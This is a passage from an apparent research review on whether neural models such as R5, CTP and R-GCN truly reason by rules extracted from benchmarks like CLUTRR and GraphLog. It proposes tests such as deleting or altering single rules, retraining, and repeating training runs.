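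Mohsenvand's block has much less freedom, since it chooses between relations only when the rules derive more than one. Its exact match is therefore the best evidence so far that a trained model applies a benchmark's own rules. However, Mohsenvand built the repeated application of rules into the block, so the experiment does not show that a network would learn this by itself.

Faithful extraction gives a different guarantee, because two programs can derive the same facts from every graph and still take different steps.

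### Tests of the stronger claim

Researchers have already carried out some of the tests that would help to show whether a model reasons by its extracted rules:

| Test | Results so far | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Change rules and observe the answers | Zhu and colleagues randomised the conclusions of the rules in GPT-4's prompt, and accuracy collapsed | Change one rule at a time, in R5 and in ordinary networks |
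| Retrain on different rules | Lu and colleagues trained R5 on ten GraphLog worlds | Change a single rule in one world |
| Compare with a lookup program | Not reported for R5 or Mohsenvand's block | Give the program the same training samples |
| Withhold two-relation samples | Lu and colleagues did this for R5 and CTP | Repeat it for Mohsenvand's block with a new training procedure |
| Report rule precision | De Jong and Sha report it, and Mohsenvand counts surplus rules | Report it for R5 and CTP |

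#### Changing one rule

A researcher can test whether a rule contributes to a model's answers by deleting the rule, predicting which answers will change and comparing the prediction with the result. In the story about Jason, the path to Evelyn is (wife, daughter, aunt). If the researcher deletes daughter ← (wife, daughter), R5 can still merge "daughter" and "aunt" into "sister", which leaves the pair (wife, sister). CLUTRR has no rule for this pair, so R5 should fail if it has only ground-truth rules. If R5 still answers "sister", its memory must contain an extra rule.

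Networks such as R-GCN have no entry to delete. A researcher could instead continue training the network on two-relation samples that change the head of one rule. Suppose a world contains the rules r_9 ← (r_1, r_2), r_7 ← (r_9, r_5) and r_8 ← (r_4, r_5), and the new samples replace the first rule with r_4 ← (r_1, r_2). If the network applies this rule as a step in longer derivations, its answer for the path (r_1, r_2, r_5) should change from r_7 to r_8, even though the new samples don't contain that path. If it has memorised whole paths, only its answer for the two-relation path should change.

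The researcher should also test queries that do not need the changed rule. If many of those answers change too, the additional training has affected more than one rule. If the model does not update its answer for the longer path, that would be weaker evidence, because the training might have added a separate response to short paths and left the original rule in place.

#### Retraining on altered rules

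GraphLog's worlds share their relation names but not their rules, so R5's high recall in all ten worlds means its rule lists changed with the data. This makes it unlikely that the matches came from the architecture or any built-in preference for particular rules.

A stricter test would use GraphLog's generator to produce two versions of a world that differ in a single rule, then train a model on each. The rule lists extracted from the two models should differ in that rule and little else. This test would also work for networks without an explicit rule table, provided the same extraction method is used for both.

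Rathee and colleagues use a similar before-and-after comparison to test explainers. They choose nodes that a network labels incorrectly, connect each one to training nodes with the same true label, and retrain the network. If the network now labels a node correctly, the added edges probably caused the change, and a good explainer should highlight them. The changed prediction is evidence that the network uses these edges, whereas a planted pattern alone provides no such evidence.

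#### Repeating the training

One matching list may be luck, so researchers should train the model several times, as Mohsenvand did. Lu and colleagues report a spread of 0.00 for R5's recall in every GraphLog world, compared with up to 0.05 for CTP.

Runs with the same recall may not have found the same rules. In World 6, where R5's recall was 0.90, one run could have missed two rules and another two different ones. The runs could also have produced different false rules, which recall does not measure. Publishing the complete list of rules from every run would show whether the missing rules were consistently difficult to learn, and which false rules came from the data rather than from the random start.
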